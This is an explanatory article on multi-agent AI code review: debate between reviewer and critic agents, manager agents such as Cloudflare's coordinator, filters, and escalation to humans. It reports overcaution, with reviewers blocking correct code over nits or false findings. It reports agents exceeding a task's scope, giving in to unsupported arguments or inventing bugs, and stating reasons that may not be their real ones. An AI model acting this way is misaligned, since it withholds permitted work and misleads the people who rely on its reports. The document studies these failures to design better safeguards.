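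In the simple loop, the implementer acts on a finding before anyone has questioned it. Freezing the code prevents that, but the rule for accepting a change is strict. Suppose the reviewer reports a false bug, the critic refutes it and the reviewer withdraws it. Both agents now think the code is fine, but the instructions still require a revision because the agents needed a discussion to agree. Correct code passes only if neither agent raises a false objection at the first attempt, so the critic can delay it just as a second reviewer could.

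The implementer doesn't take part in the argument. In the LiveCodeBench test, its prompt is to rewrite the code "addressing the review", with no option to decline. Adversarial Review therefore doesn't show whether an implementer can persuade a reviewer to withdraw a false finding, or whether a reviewer would give in too easily. The critic is less likely than an implementer to overrate the code, because it didn't write it. But the implementer may have information about why the code looks the way it does, which the reviewer and critic can't get from a diff. Including the implementer in the negotiation could lead to better or worse outcomes than these results suggest.

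### What the tests measured

Qiu and Gill used three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained programming problems, and they used 105 of them, 57 of which are hard. SWE-PRBench scores review comments by comparing them with those of human reviewers. The score here is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect review. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to check each fix. In MARS, the main competing method, three reviewers work separately and a manager agent combines their reports.

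| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench | Hard problems solved | SWE-PRBench (F1) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | 71.6% |
| Review of its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 | 0.495 | – |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review, new prompts | 3 | – | – | 0.533 | – |

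These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives MARS 85% and 43 hard problems on LiveCodeBench, but the gains it gives, 5 percentage points and 3 hard problems, match the table.

On LiveCodeBench, Adversarial Review solved about ten more problems than the implementer did with no review. That difference has a standard error of about 5 points, which puts it on the edge of what chance could produce. Adversarial Review solved about five more problems than MARS, a difference well within chance. The gains may also come from extra revision rather than from the argument between the agents. With one or two reviewers, the implementer revised its code only once, whereas under Adversarial Review it kept revising until the first review was clean.

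The gain on SWE-bench Verified is 3.6 points, or 18 issues. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.752 × 0.248/500 + 0.716 × 0.284/500) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −2 to +9 points, so the gain could be chance. Both methods worked on the same 500 issues, however, and a paired comparison would be more sensitive. It needs the number of issues that only one of the two methods solved. If that number were 84 or less, a lead of 18 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Qiu and Gill give only the totals.

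Even if the gain is real, it could have several causes. On this benchmark, Adversarial Review also made the implementer write a plan, which the reviewer and critic examined before coding began. The other two methods did not include that step. Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as the implementer working without review. An implementer that used the same number of tokens on several independent attempts, with some way to pick the best, might have done as well. One issue could take up to 40 calls to the reviewer and critic, with five rounds for each of two versions of the plan and two of the code.

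### False consensus and its repair

SWE-PRBench is the clearest test of the argument itself, because the agents only review the code and nobody revises it. The original version of Adversarial Review scored 0.457 on this benchmark, the lowest of the methods compared and below a single reviewer.

In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then changed its verdict to "agree", so the final review left out the bug. The review scored 0.286 on this change, while MARS caught the bug and scored 0.667. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* describes a similar weakness in AI judges, which may echo a confident or well-phrased answer even when it contains serious errors.

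In another case, the agents agreed on too much. The reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative bug of its own. The benchmark's judge model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

Qiu and Gill call this problem false consensus, agreement between agents that the evidence doesn't support. It is easy to mistake for independent confirmation because the final record shows two agents with the same opinion. In the first case, a team that read only the outcome would have seen that the reviewer approved and the critic agreed.

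Their repair changed only the prompts. The critic now has to choose between two kinds of disagreement, and each requires a different answer:

| Critic's verdict | When it applies | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every finding is real and none is missing | Keep all the findings unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | Code in the diff contradicts a finding | Revise or drop the finding |
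| Disagree, with a concern | The critic has doubts but no code to contradict the finding | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding |

A critic could answer the false report that `average_rating` divides by zero by citing the line that handles an empty list, and the reviewer should then drop the finding. If the critic merely thinks a crash is unlikely and calls the finding speculative, the reviewer must not drop it for that reason alone. The reviewer then has to look for the line that settles the question.

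With the new prompts, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest score in the comparison. But Qiu and Gill wrote those prompts to address failures they had found on this same benchmark, and the rival methods had no second attempt, so the score is weaker evidence for the new prompts than it appears. The run on SWE-bench Verified used the original prompts, so there is no evidence yet that the new ones lead to better code.

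Weak claims can also survive under the new prompts. The reviewer must include any missed bug the critic adds, whatever the verdict, so the pressure to yield now falls on the reviewer. This rule would have kept the real bug in the review in the first case, but it would also let in a speculative one like that in the second. Each concern has only two permitted outcomes, and both require code from the diff. The reviewer can't honestly choose either if the deciding line is in another file or the question is about what the team wants.

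### A bug found and a patch spoiled

Two issues from SWE-bench Verified show how much the outcome of a dispute depends on what the critic objects to. The first was in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When several charts share an axis, a user can hide the duplicate labels, but clearing a chart made the labels reappear. The function that clears the axis erased the setting that hid them.

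Without review, the implementer wrote a 45-line patch that restored the setting after the function had erased it. The MARS patch did much the same in 50 lines, and both failed the hidden tests. In the Adversarial Review run, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it and the two agreed at once. The implementer then wrote a patch of about 20 lines that stopped the function from erasing the setting, and only this patch passed. The critic had claimed that a particular function caused the fault, and the reviewer could check this by reading the code.

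The second issue, from the astronomy library astropy, was a request for one new option, `header_rows`, when writing a table in a certain text format. Without review, the implementer added the option in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the Adversarial Review run, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The implementer added a new `read()` function and removed an existing setting, and the 32-line patch failed, which Qiu and Gill blame on the additions.

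Qiu and Gill say that disagreement widened the patch in the astropy case, but their account suggests the problem was that no agent objected to the extra changes. Their critic prompts for the other two benchmarks cover real and missed bugs but not scope, whereas the MARS prompts do tell reviewers to check for unrelated additions. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope. An implementer with the right to challenge findings could also have objected, since the issue was only about writing tables.

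### When debate beats independent answers

Most research on arguments between models uses questions with known answers. In a typical debate, several models answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. A majority vote then decides the final answer. Since voting alone can improve on a single answer, a fair test of debate compares its result with a vote taken before any discussion.

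Debate between agents often does no better than a simple vote. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did not reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72%, the best form of debate 74%, and a simple vote 77%.

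Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents learn by counting one another's answers. Suppose an agent's confidence in the right answer is p, with a weight equal to m past answers. It now reads n answers from agents that are each right with probability p, and counts each one as new evidence. On average np of them are right, so its expected confidence afterwards is

(mp + np)/(m + n) = p.

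Some agents switch to the right answer and others switch away from it, but average accuracy stays the same. This result assumes that agents only count answers. Debate can do better if something makes right answers harder to abandon than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed this by locking in each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%.

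Nobody can lock in the correct answers to an exam without already knowing them. In a dispute over code, testing the disputed case can partly serve the same purpose, because the result doesn't depend on how confident the other agent sounds. Agents negotiating about code therefore have an advantage over those in most of the debates in the research, but only if they run the test or at least read the code.

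Without such a check, agreement quickly loses its value as evidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, comparing debates among three copies of each model with runs in which the copies reconsidered their answers alone. Debate beat the initial vote by about one percentage point for two of the models and showed no clear gain for the third. But debate also made all three agents settle on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than working alone did. After twelve rounds, three debating agents carried about as much information as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that never talked.

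Much of this agreement came from agents joining the side that already had more support. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous adopted the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. In the same way, a lone reviewer that has found a real bug could lose to two that missed it. Recording each agent's verdict before it reads the others' would help, since the agents are most independent then.

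The reasons agents give for changing their minds may not be the real ones. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other answers, before writing any reasoning. Of the agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13% to 35% of those that changed it while working alone. The agents had often decided before they wrote an explanation. When a critic withdraws an objection, the loop should check the code the critic cites and give little weight to how convinced the critic sounds.

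The effect of debate also depends on the kind of question. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups of models tested, but raised it on school mathematics in six of the ten. Many of these differences are small. Debate may work better for mathematics because agents can redo the calculations, which common-sense questions don't have.

Perhaps no level of stubbornness suits every dispute. When Smit and colleagues told agents how often to agree with each other, more agreement helped on medical questions but hurt on arithmetic puzzles designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. An agent should defer more to a reviewer that is usually right than to one that makes plausible mistakes, but it can't know in advance whether a given comment is correct or a plausible mistake.

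The debate experiments closest to code review come from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. Pairs of models looked for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. When the models had to defend opposite sides, they misread requirements and made overconfident claims, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 F2 points lower than the better model alone. F2 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. Pairs that sought agreement did better, but the stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with the weaker one.

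Chen and colleagues then told the models to add missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. The models debated only if they disagreed at the start. A program checked that every quotation matched the source exactly, and a judge model read the exchange and decided. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good alone. Together they scored 2.6 or 2.1 points higher than the better of the two, depending on which one also served as the judge. With a much weaker partner, the result ranged from 1.5 points worse to 2.5 points better.

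A review loop could use the same check on quotations. A program can easily confirm that a cited line exists, though this doesn't show whether the line supports the argument. Chen and colleagues also found that different models tend to make different mistakes. A perfect judge choosing between two models' verdicts would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. Qiu and Gill used the same model for all three agents, so a critic that runs on another company's model might catch more, although they did not test this.

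There is also evidence that debate is a poor default. *The Cost of Consensus* found that copies of one model did better when they corrected their own work alone than when they debated without guidance. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions the agent had already answered correctly. The paper recommends starting a debate only when it is likely to help. In a review loop, that could mean starting one only when the implementer challenges a blocking finding.

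These results cover a narrow range of designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, finds that most of the field uses one pattern, in which every agent reads every other agent's full text and a vote decides the outcome. Researchers adopted this pattern by convention and seldom compared it with alternatives. The poor results therefore count less against a short exchange between two agents that must cite code.

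### Which disputes negotiation can settle

An exchange between agents works best when each can check what the other cites. The table applies this to disputes that could arise in the online shop.

| Dispute | What would settle it | Can the agents settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does `average_rating([])` crash? | The result of the call | Yes |
| Does any caller of `find_customer` rely on getting `None`? | A search of the code, and tests of the callers | Usually |
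| Should a gift card count toward the 50-euro threshold? | The specification, if it covers gift cards | Only if it does |
| Is `order_total` a better name than `total`? | The style guide or the surrounding code | Only by applying the rule |
| Should a rare display error delay the release? | The team's priorities | No |

If the specification doesn't mention gift cards, the agents can still agree, but they will be guessing what the shop wants. More rounds won't improve the guess, because neither agent has the missing information. The same goes for priorities. Whether an error should delay a release depends on customers, deadlines and other work, which the repository may not mention.

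When the agents disagree on a matter of taste, one will probably give in eventually, so the outcome depends on which agent is more compliant. Google's rule of leaving such choices to the code's author would end the dispute without discussion.

The implementer and the reviewer could also use the three verdicts to negotiate, with the implementer in the critic's place. The implementer would accept a finding, cite code or a test result against it, or state a concern that the reviewer has to resolve with evidence. The reviewer would need a fourth option, absent from the current prompts, to report that nothing in the repository settles the question. Neither agent should be able to withdraw a finding or a challenge without naming the code, test or document that changed its position. That rule would have prevented the critic in Qiu and Gill's example from withdrawing its finding of a real bug in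 response to an argument that cited no evidence.

Such an exchange probably needs fewer than five rounds. In the matplotlib case, the agents agreed as soon as the critic pointed out the mistake. If a round adds no new evidence, another is more likely to make one agent give in than to show who is right, so the loop should stop the exchange, keep the finding open and pass on both positions with the evidence for each.

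## When should a manager agent decide?

A manager agent should decide when review findings overlap or conflict and the code, tests or written requirements contain enough information to choose between them. It can combine several reviews into one set of instructions and stop a review loop that no longer improves the code. But it can make a single agent's mistake final, so each of its powers needs a limit.

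### Six powers and the deadlocks they end

A team can give a manager agent any combination of six powers:

| Power | Deadlock it can end | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Several reviewers report one fault in different words | A detail that only one report contained disappears |
| Lower a severity | A nit keeps the loop running | A real bug goes into the product as a suggestion |
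| Drop a finding | A reviewer keeps repeating a false claim | A true finding disappears |
| Choose a remedy | Reviewers agree on the fault but want incompatible fixes | The implementer receives one clear but wrong instruction |
| End the loop | New comments no longer justify another round | Unsettled code counts as approved |
| Call a human | The requirements contradict each other | A person has to answer a question the agents could have settled |

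In Contrast Security's email-change run, merging the reports and choosing a remedy would have mattered most. A manager could have replaced the four reports of the bypass, and the conflicting instructions for closing it, with one ruling, such as this invented one:

```
Merged:    four reports that the old endpoint still changes the email
Remedy:    ignore the email field and process the rest of the request
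Not used:  returning an error, because callers send the whole record
Test:      a request with a new email succeeds and changes no email
Severity:  blocking
```

The test gives the reviewers something to check in the next round, so they don't have to agree on the wording of the remedy.

Letting a manager agent drop findings could save many rounds. In the earlier illustration, four reviewers each raised a false blocking finding with probability 0.3 in every round, and correct code failed three rounds in a row 44% of the time. If a manager removed 80% of those false findings, each reviewer's effective rate would fall to 0.06. Correct code would then pass a round with probability 0.94⁴, or about 78%, and fail three in a row about 1% of the time.

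A manager agent's instructions matter as much as its powers. Bondarchuk's manager agent could submit code at any time, but it sent back every nit until he told it to return only serious findings. A manager probably also shouldn't raise new findings, because it would then be another reviewer that can hold up correct code.

### Cloudflare's coordinator

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a manager agent that reviews code changes across the company. When an engineer opens a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), the system first checks the size of the change and which files it touches. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets the manager and one general reviewer. Larger changes, and any that touch security-related files, can get up to seven specialist reviewers in areas such as security, performance, code quality and documentation.

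The manager, which Cloudflare calls the coordinator, merges duplicate findings and moves misplaced ones to the right category. It then drops nits, speculation, false positives and findings that contradict the project's conventions. When it is unsure, it can read the source code. It posts one review, and its decision follows written rules:

| What remains after filtering | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
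| Other suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to the running product | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| A critical finding or a risk to the running product | Block the merge |

These rules deliberately favour approval, much as Google's guide does for human reviewers. A human reviewer can also comment "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the agents found. For smaller disagreements, a developer can reply "won't fix", and the system treats the finding as resolved. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either closes the discussion or argues back. Because the coordinator chose to post the finding, a fresh agent might judge the challenge better.

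Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. It reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. At 2.7 reviews per merge request, that is about $3.25 per merge request and $156,000 for the month. The most expensive models, which Cloudflare reserves for the coordinator (its manager agent), accounted for about 52% of the total cost, so the manager cost roughly as much as all the reviewers together.

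Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. This isn't an error rate, because many of the other merge requests were never blocked, and an engineer who thought a finding was wrong could reply to it or change the code anyway. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings the coordinator dropped or how many of those it posted were correct. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its table 6,460 of the code quality reviewer's 74,898 findings are critical, or 8.6%.

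Cloudflare later limited when its agents can block a change over its engineering standards. Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that a violation can hold up a change only if the standard uses the word "MUST" and its status is "enforced". Other violations produce advice. The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them, about 7%. Under a rule like this, the reviewer in the shipping example could not have blocked the change over the name `total` unless a mandatory standard covered it. Cloudflare is also moving requirements that a program can check into linters, which scan code against fixed rules in milliseconds, so a manager has no reason to rule on them.

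### What MARS gains by keeping reviewers apart

At Cloudflare, the specialists report to the coordinator and don't debate one another. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement on exam questions. An author agent writes an answer with its reasoning. Each reviewer reads it separately and gives a verdict, a confidence score and reasons. A manager agent, called the meta-reviewer, reads all the reviews and either accepts the answer or returns it with one set of suggestions. The author agent never receives the individual reviews, so it doesn't have to reconcile them.

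In one example, a question about the weights of four dogs gives the first dog's weight as 10 pounds, but the author recalculated it and got the final answer wrong. One reviewer identified this error, while the other said only that the calculations were incorrect. The meta-reviewer told the author to recalculate from the correct weight, and the author then answered correctly.

Agents read much less in total when reviewers work separately. In a debate among n agents, each agent reads every other agent's answer, for a total of n(n − 1) readings per round. In MARS, each of m reviewers reads the author's answer, the meta-reviewer reads that answer and the m reviews, and the author reads one reply, for a total of 2m + 2 readings. With ten agents in total, debate needs 90 readings per round and MARS needs 18.

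In tests, MARS used about half as many tokens as debate. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini averaged 7,903 tokens per question with MARS and 17,083 with debate. Accuracy was 48.3% with MARS and 47.5% with debate, too close to show a real difference over three runs on samples of 100 questions. A simple vote among several answers from the same model scored 40.7% and used only 2,910 tokens. On school mathematics, where Llama 3.3 70B was already right 97% of the time, MARS used more than twice as many tokens as a vote for almost the same score.

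The separation also keeps a lone dissenting reviewer from giving in to the majority before the manager reads its verdict. Batra and colleagues found that agents often gave in this way during debates. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, but not this benefit, on questions with known answers, using models that are now old. Qiu and Gill found that MARS did only one percentage point better than no review on real coding issues.

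The meta-reviewer also needs a way to weigh the reviews, and the confidence scores help less than they seem to. A model that states its own confidence tends to overstate it, so MARS calculates a score from the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens in its review:

confidence = exp((1/N) × Σ log P(tokenₖ)).

The score measures how predictable the text was to the model that generated it, so a false claim about code in standard phrasing could score higher than a true but unusual one.

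Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-reviewer can overturn a correct answer. They tell the author agent to stand by its answer if it disagrees, but can't guarantee that it will. When they gave some reviewers an aggressive persona, those reviewers needlessly criticised correct answers. This confused the meta-reviewer and led to unnecessary corrections, so a manager still depends on the quality of the findings it receives.

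### A filter that can only delete

A team can also limit a manager to deleting review comments. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer from the Chinese company Alibaba and several universities. The system assigns an agent to each changed file and lets the agent search the rest of the repository. When the agent has finished, a filter receives only the agent's comments and the file's diff. It tries to refute each comment and deletes those that the diff directly contradicts. The filter can't write or edit comments, and if the system can't parse its output, every comment stays.

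The filter uses the same model as the reviewer but has less information. Li and colleagues argue that a model tends to confirm its earlier conclusions when it rereads its own work with the same material, and that removing the material prevents this. The missing information also limits what the filter can judge. If a reviewer claims that `average_rating` has no check for an empty list and the diff contains that check, the filter should delete the comment. If the reviewer claims that a caller in another file can't handle `None`, the filter should keep the comment even if it is false, because the diff can't disprove it.

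A filter that reads only the diff can catch only some false positives. In the CodeRabbit study by Lin and colleagues, more than half of the false positives came from misunderstanding the wider system or not seeing other files, and the filter will let most of those through.

*HalluJudge* (2026) takes a less cautious approach. It has a model argue for and against each comment, then choose the better-supported side. It treats a comment as suspect if the diff contradicts it or merely fails to support it. That should catch more invented problems, but it could also flag a true report about another file, which is the kind of finding the Alibaba filter protects.

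Li and colleagues tested their whole system, OpenCodeReview, on 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments, a benchmark that several of the researchers had helped build. They compared it with the review command in Anthropic's Claude Code, running both on Claude Opus 4.6. 34% of OpenCodeReview's comments matched a verified comment, compared with 7% of Claude Code's. But OpenCodeReview found only 20% of the verified comments, while Claude Code found 29% by posting almost seven times as many comments. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 25.1% for OpenCodeReview and 11.6% for Claude Code.

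Li and colleagues credit the filter with the higher precision, but their comparison includes no run with the filter switched off. The systems also differ in their tools, their rules for choosing files and how they divide the work. The cost of removing the filter is therefore unknown, though some arithmetic suggests what it might be. OpenCodeReview posted 889 comments, of which 301 matched. If the filter had deleted another 300, all of them false, then F1 without it would be

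2 × 301/(889 + 300 + 1,505) ≈ 22.3%.

In that case the filter would account for less than 3 points of the 13.5-point lead. It would have to delete far more than 300 false comments to explain most of the lead.

### Central control compared with discussion

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared managers with discussion among equals more broadly, across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. In the centralised design, a manager divides the task, gives the parts to other agents and checks what they return. In the decentralised design, the agents discuss the task until they agree. All designs had the same limit on total steps. The table gives average success rates on the four sets of tasks for which the paper's text gives results for both designs.

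| Task | One agent | With a manager | Discussion among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The manager did slightly better than discussion on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts at the same time. Discussion did better on the other three tasks. Both designs did badly at planning, because each step depended on the one before and dividing the task created needless work.

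The remaining two sets of tasks are closer to programming. On SWE-bench Verified, every team design scored lower than a single agent, by 2% to 15% of the single agent's score. On a set of command-line tasks, teams with a manager scored 19% below a single agent, while agents that worked separately scored 2% above it. Each combination ran on only 20 of these tasks, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

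Even in the coding tasks, the agents had to produce a fix together, whereas a manager in a review loop judges findings about existing code. Because the budgets were equal, any steps a team used to coordinate were unavailable for solving the task. In a review loop, the manager's steps are usually additional. Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to put a manager in charge of writing code that one agent could write alone, but they provide little evidence of how well a manager would rule on a disputed comment.

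Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately but only 4.4-fold with a manager. These figures don't count wrong results; they estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The separate agents also had nobody to check their work, since the system just joined their outputs. The figures therefore support having some kind of check, which need not be a manager.

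### Shared blind spots

A manager that runs on the same model as the reviewers may accept a false finding for the same reason they raised it. The nine AI judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones, so such a manager's agreement may add very little. If the manager in the earlier calculation repeats the reviewer's mistake on half of the false findings and catches 80% of the rest, it removes 40% of them instead of 80%, and each reviewer's effective rate is 0.18. Correct code then fails three rounds in a row about 16% of the time, compared with 1% with an independent manager and 44% with no manager.

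The obvious remedy is to use a different model. Wang and colleagues tried several mixtures of GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral 8x22b on the science questions. Their best result, 46.4%, came when Mixtral wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 did all the reviewing and managing. When they changed only the manager, to Mixtral, the score was 41.7%. The lower score is surprising because Mixtral was the stronger model, and it could mean that a manager catches different errors when it isn't the model that wrote the answer. But with 300 answers per mixture, the 4.7-point gap could be chance. When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, scores were about 3 points higher with Mixtral as the manager.

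Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Models from different families still shared errors in the panel of ten judges discussed earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that different information may matter more than a different model, but they didn't compare the two. Relying on a test result is safer than either, because it doesn't depend on any model's opinion.

A manager may also favour one party for a bad reason, such as a resemblance to its own work, a confident tone or the number of reviewers who agree, so it should base its ruling on the cited code, test or document. The loop could hide the reviewers' names, confidence scores and the number who agreed until the manager has examined that evidence.

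### What the manager needs to know

A manager may have no more information than the agents whose dispute it is settling. The meta-reviewer in MARS receives only the question, the answer and the reviews, so it can only guess if the fact needed to settle the dispute is in none of them. Cloudflare's coordinator can read the source code, which is enough to confirm that a function already handles an error. But Cloudflare says its AI reviewers struggle to determine why a system has its present design and whether a change breaks other programs that depend on it. The coordinator probably has the same difficulties, because that information is often outside the repository.

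A manager that chooses between remedies should be able to run the tests and read the specification, even if the reviewers can't. It could then try the call `average_rating([])` itself, or discover that rejecting requests with an email field breaks existing callers. Alibaba's design deliberately keeps information from the filter, which needs only the diff because it deletes only comments that it can disprove from the diff. A manager needs more because choosing a remedy requires knowing how the rest of the program depends on the code.

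A manager agent should call a human when the specification doesn't cover the dispute, as with the shop's gift cards, because picking an answer would set policy for the owners.

### True findings that disappear

A dropped finding is harder to notice than a wrong edit because it doesn't appear in the diff. Some filtering rules make dropped findings likely. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes a manager that merges comments from several reviewers and removes those that only one reviewer made. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a real bug. At least one notices it 78% of the time, but at least two notice it only 35% of the time, so the rule discards more than half of the bugs they find.

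The same rule removes most independent mistakes. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of making a particular false claim, the chance that it reaches the implementer falls from 27% to 3%. The trade-off might be worthwhile for nits but not for security flaws. The rule would suit a system like Cloudflare's especially badly, because the security specialist may be the only reviewer looking for a given flaw.

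Merging similar comments can also lose information. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), a review system from ByteDance, groups similar comments and keeps one from each group at random. In the email-change run, that could have left only the instruction to reject the request, the remedy that broke existing callers. A manager should compare the proposed remedies before it discards any.

The evidence needed to drop a finding should depend on the kind of problem it describes. Given the losses assumed earlier and no reliable way to check, a manager should drop an ordinary bug report only if it is less than about 36% likely to be right, and a security report only if it is less than about 5% likely to be right. A manager can therefore reasonably drop a style comment for being speculative, but that is a weak reason to drop a report that strangers can take over an account.

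Each ruling should go into a log that records the original finding, what the manager did with it and the evidence it relied on. If a bug later reaches customers, the team can check whether a reviewer had reported it. The team can also use the log to estimate how often the manager is wrong. If someone checks 30 randomly chosen dropped findings and none is true, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all dropped findings are true. That limit is still too high for security findings, so a person should read every security finding the manager drops.

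## When and how should a dispute go to a human?

A dispute should go to a human when only a human has the authority to decide it, or when a human's answer would prevent more harm than the interruption and delay cause. Coding agents often fail to notice when they are in either situation, so a team can't rely on them to ask. The team also has to limit the number of questions, because people who get too many may start approving whatever the agents suggest.

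### Ability and authority

An agent may lack the ability to work out the right answer, or it may lack authority because the decision belongs to someone else. A better model or access to more documents can make up for a lack of ability, but neither gives the agent authority. Even if an agent correctly predicts that the shop's owner would accept a small security risk, the owner still has to accept it, because the owner will answer for the consequences.

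| Kind of dispute | Example from the online shop | What the agents lack |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | Does buying a gift card count toward the 50-euro threshold for free delivery? | Ability, because the specification doesn't cover it, and authority, because the answer sets policy |
| Contradictory requirements | One section applies the threshold before discounts, another after them | Authority to choose between the sections |
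| Accepted risk | A rare fault shows the wrong delivery date, and the launch is tomorrow | Authority to launch with a known fault |
| Irreversible action | The change deletes old orders that the accountants may need | Authority to destroy records |
| Unwritten company knowledge | The team agreed in a meeting to leave the checkout alone until after a sale | Ability, because no file mentions the agreement |

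Danjou gives similar examples of unwritten knowledge in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, such as a customer who left because of an earlier, cleverer version of a feature. Agents can be right about the code without knowing about such events. He recommends connecting agents to tickets, design documents and incident reports, which lets them settle some of these disputes themselves.

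An owner can also grant authority in advance. The shop's owner, for example, might let the agents decide any question that affects fewer than 1% of orders and is easy to reverse. Sometimes the team can remove the need for permission by making a change reversible, such as by archiving the old orders instead of deleting them.

### Tufano's case for reviewers that ask and escalate

Most AI reviewers can only comment. In *Code Review is a Conversation*, Tufano (2026) argues that they should also be able to ask questions, abstain and escalate. This vision paper from July 2026 sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment.

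Tufano traces the problem partly to training data. Researchers usually pair a code change with a review comment, and they often discard comments that belonged to a longer discussion or did not lead to a clear local edit. This removes cases where a reviewer asked a question, received an explanation and dropped the matter, so models are trained on few disagreements that end without an edit.

The paper proposes seven actions for an AI review assistant:

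| Action | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Is this behaviour intended for an edge case? | Assumptions stay hidden |
| Request evidence | Suggest a regression test or a benchmark | The debate rests on opinion |
| Explain | Point to a project convention | The reasons for a decision get lost |
| Compare | Set out the trade-offs between two designs | Nobody examines the alternatives properly |
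| Summarize | List what is settled and what is still open | Discussions end ambiguously |
| Escalate | Recommend that a maintainer confirm a design decision | The AI exceeds its authority |
| Abstain | Stay silent about a weak or duplicate concern | People tire of excessive comments |

The assistant would choose among these actions in a five-stage loop. It would observe the state of the review, estimate whether stepping in would help, select an action, and update its assessment as replies and test results arrive. Near the merge, it would record what people decided, on what evidence, and which concerns they deferred or rejected. If a reviewer had a concern about a timeout, for example, the assistant could ask the author whether the limit applies to retries, check the code against the answer, and request a test if there isn't one.

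Escalation and abstention are the least developed parts of the proposal. Tufano illustrates the other five actions with real GitHub comments by human reviewers, but gives no such examples for these two. The paper also leaves open how an assistant should estimate whether a question is worth asking.

### When a human's answer is worth the interruption

When agents have the authority to settle a dispute, a team can compare expected losses to decide whether to call a human. It should call one when the expected loss from the best automatic decision is greater than the expected loss from human error plus the losses from using the human's attention and waiting for an answer.

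Let W be the loss from a wrong decision, r the probability that the best automatic decision is wrong, and e the probability that the human is wrong. With A for the cost of attention and D for the cost of delay, the rule is to escalate when

rW > A + D + eW, or equivalently r > e + (A + D)/W.

The human therefore has to be more reliable than the agents by a margin of (A + D)/W, which shrinks as the stakes rise. The values in the table are all invented. It assumes an answer takes 10 minutes of attention, the delay does as much harm as 15 minutes of lost work, and the human is wrong 5% of the time.

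| Dispute | Work lost if the decision is wrong | Escalate if the automatic decision is more likely to be wrong than |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a variable | 20 minutes | Never escalate |
| Gift cards and free delivery | 4 hours | 15% |
| Possible account takeover | 40 hours | 6% |

If the agents have no evidence about gift cards, their guess has about a 50% chance of being wrong, which gives an expected loss of 120 minutes. Asking a human gives an expected loss of 37 minutes (10 for attention, 15 for delay and 12 for human error). If the human were tired or badly informed and wrong 20% of the time, asking would be worthwhile only if the agents' chance of being wrong were above 30%, rather than 15%.

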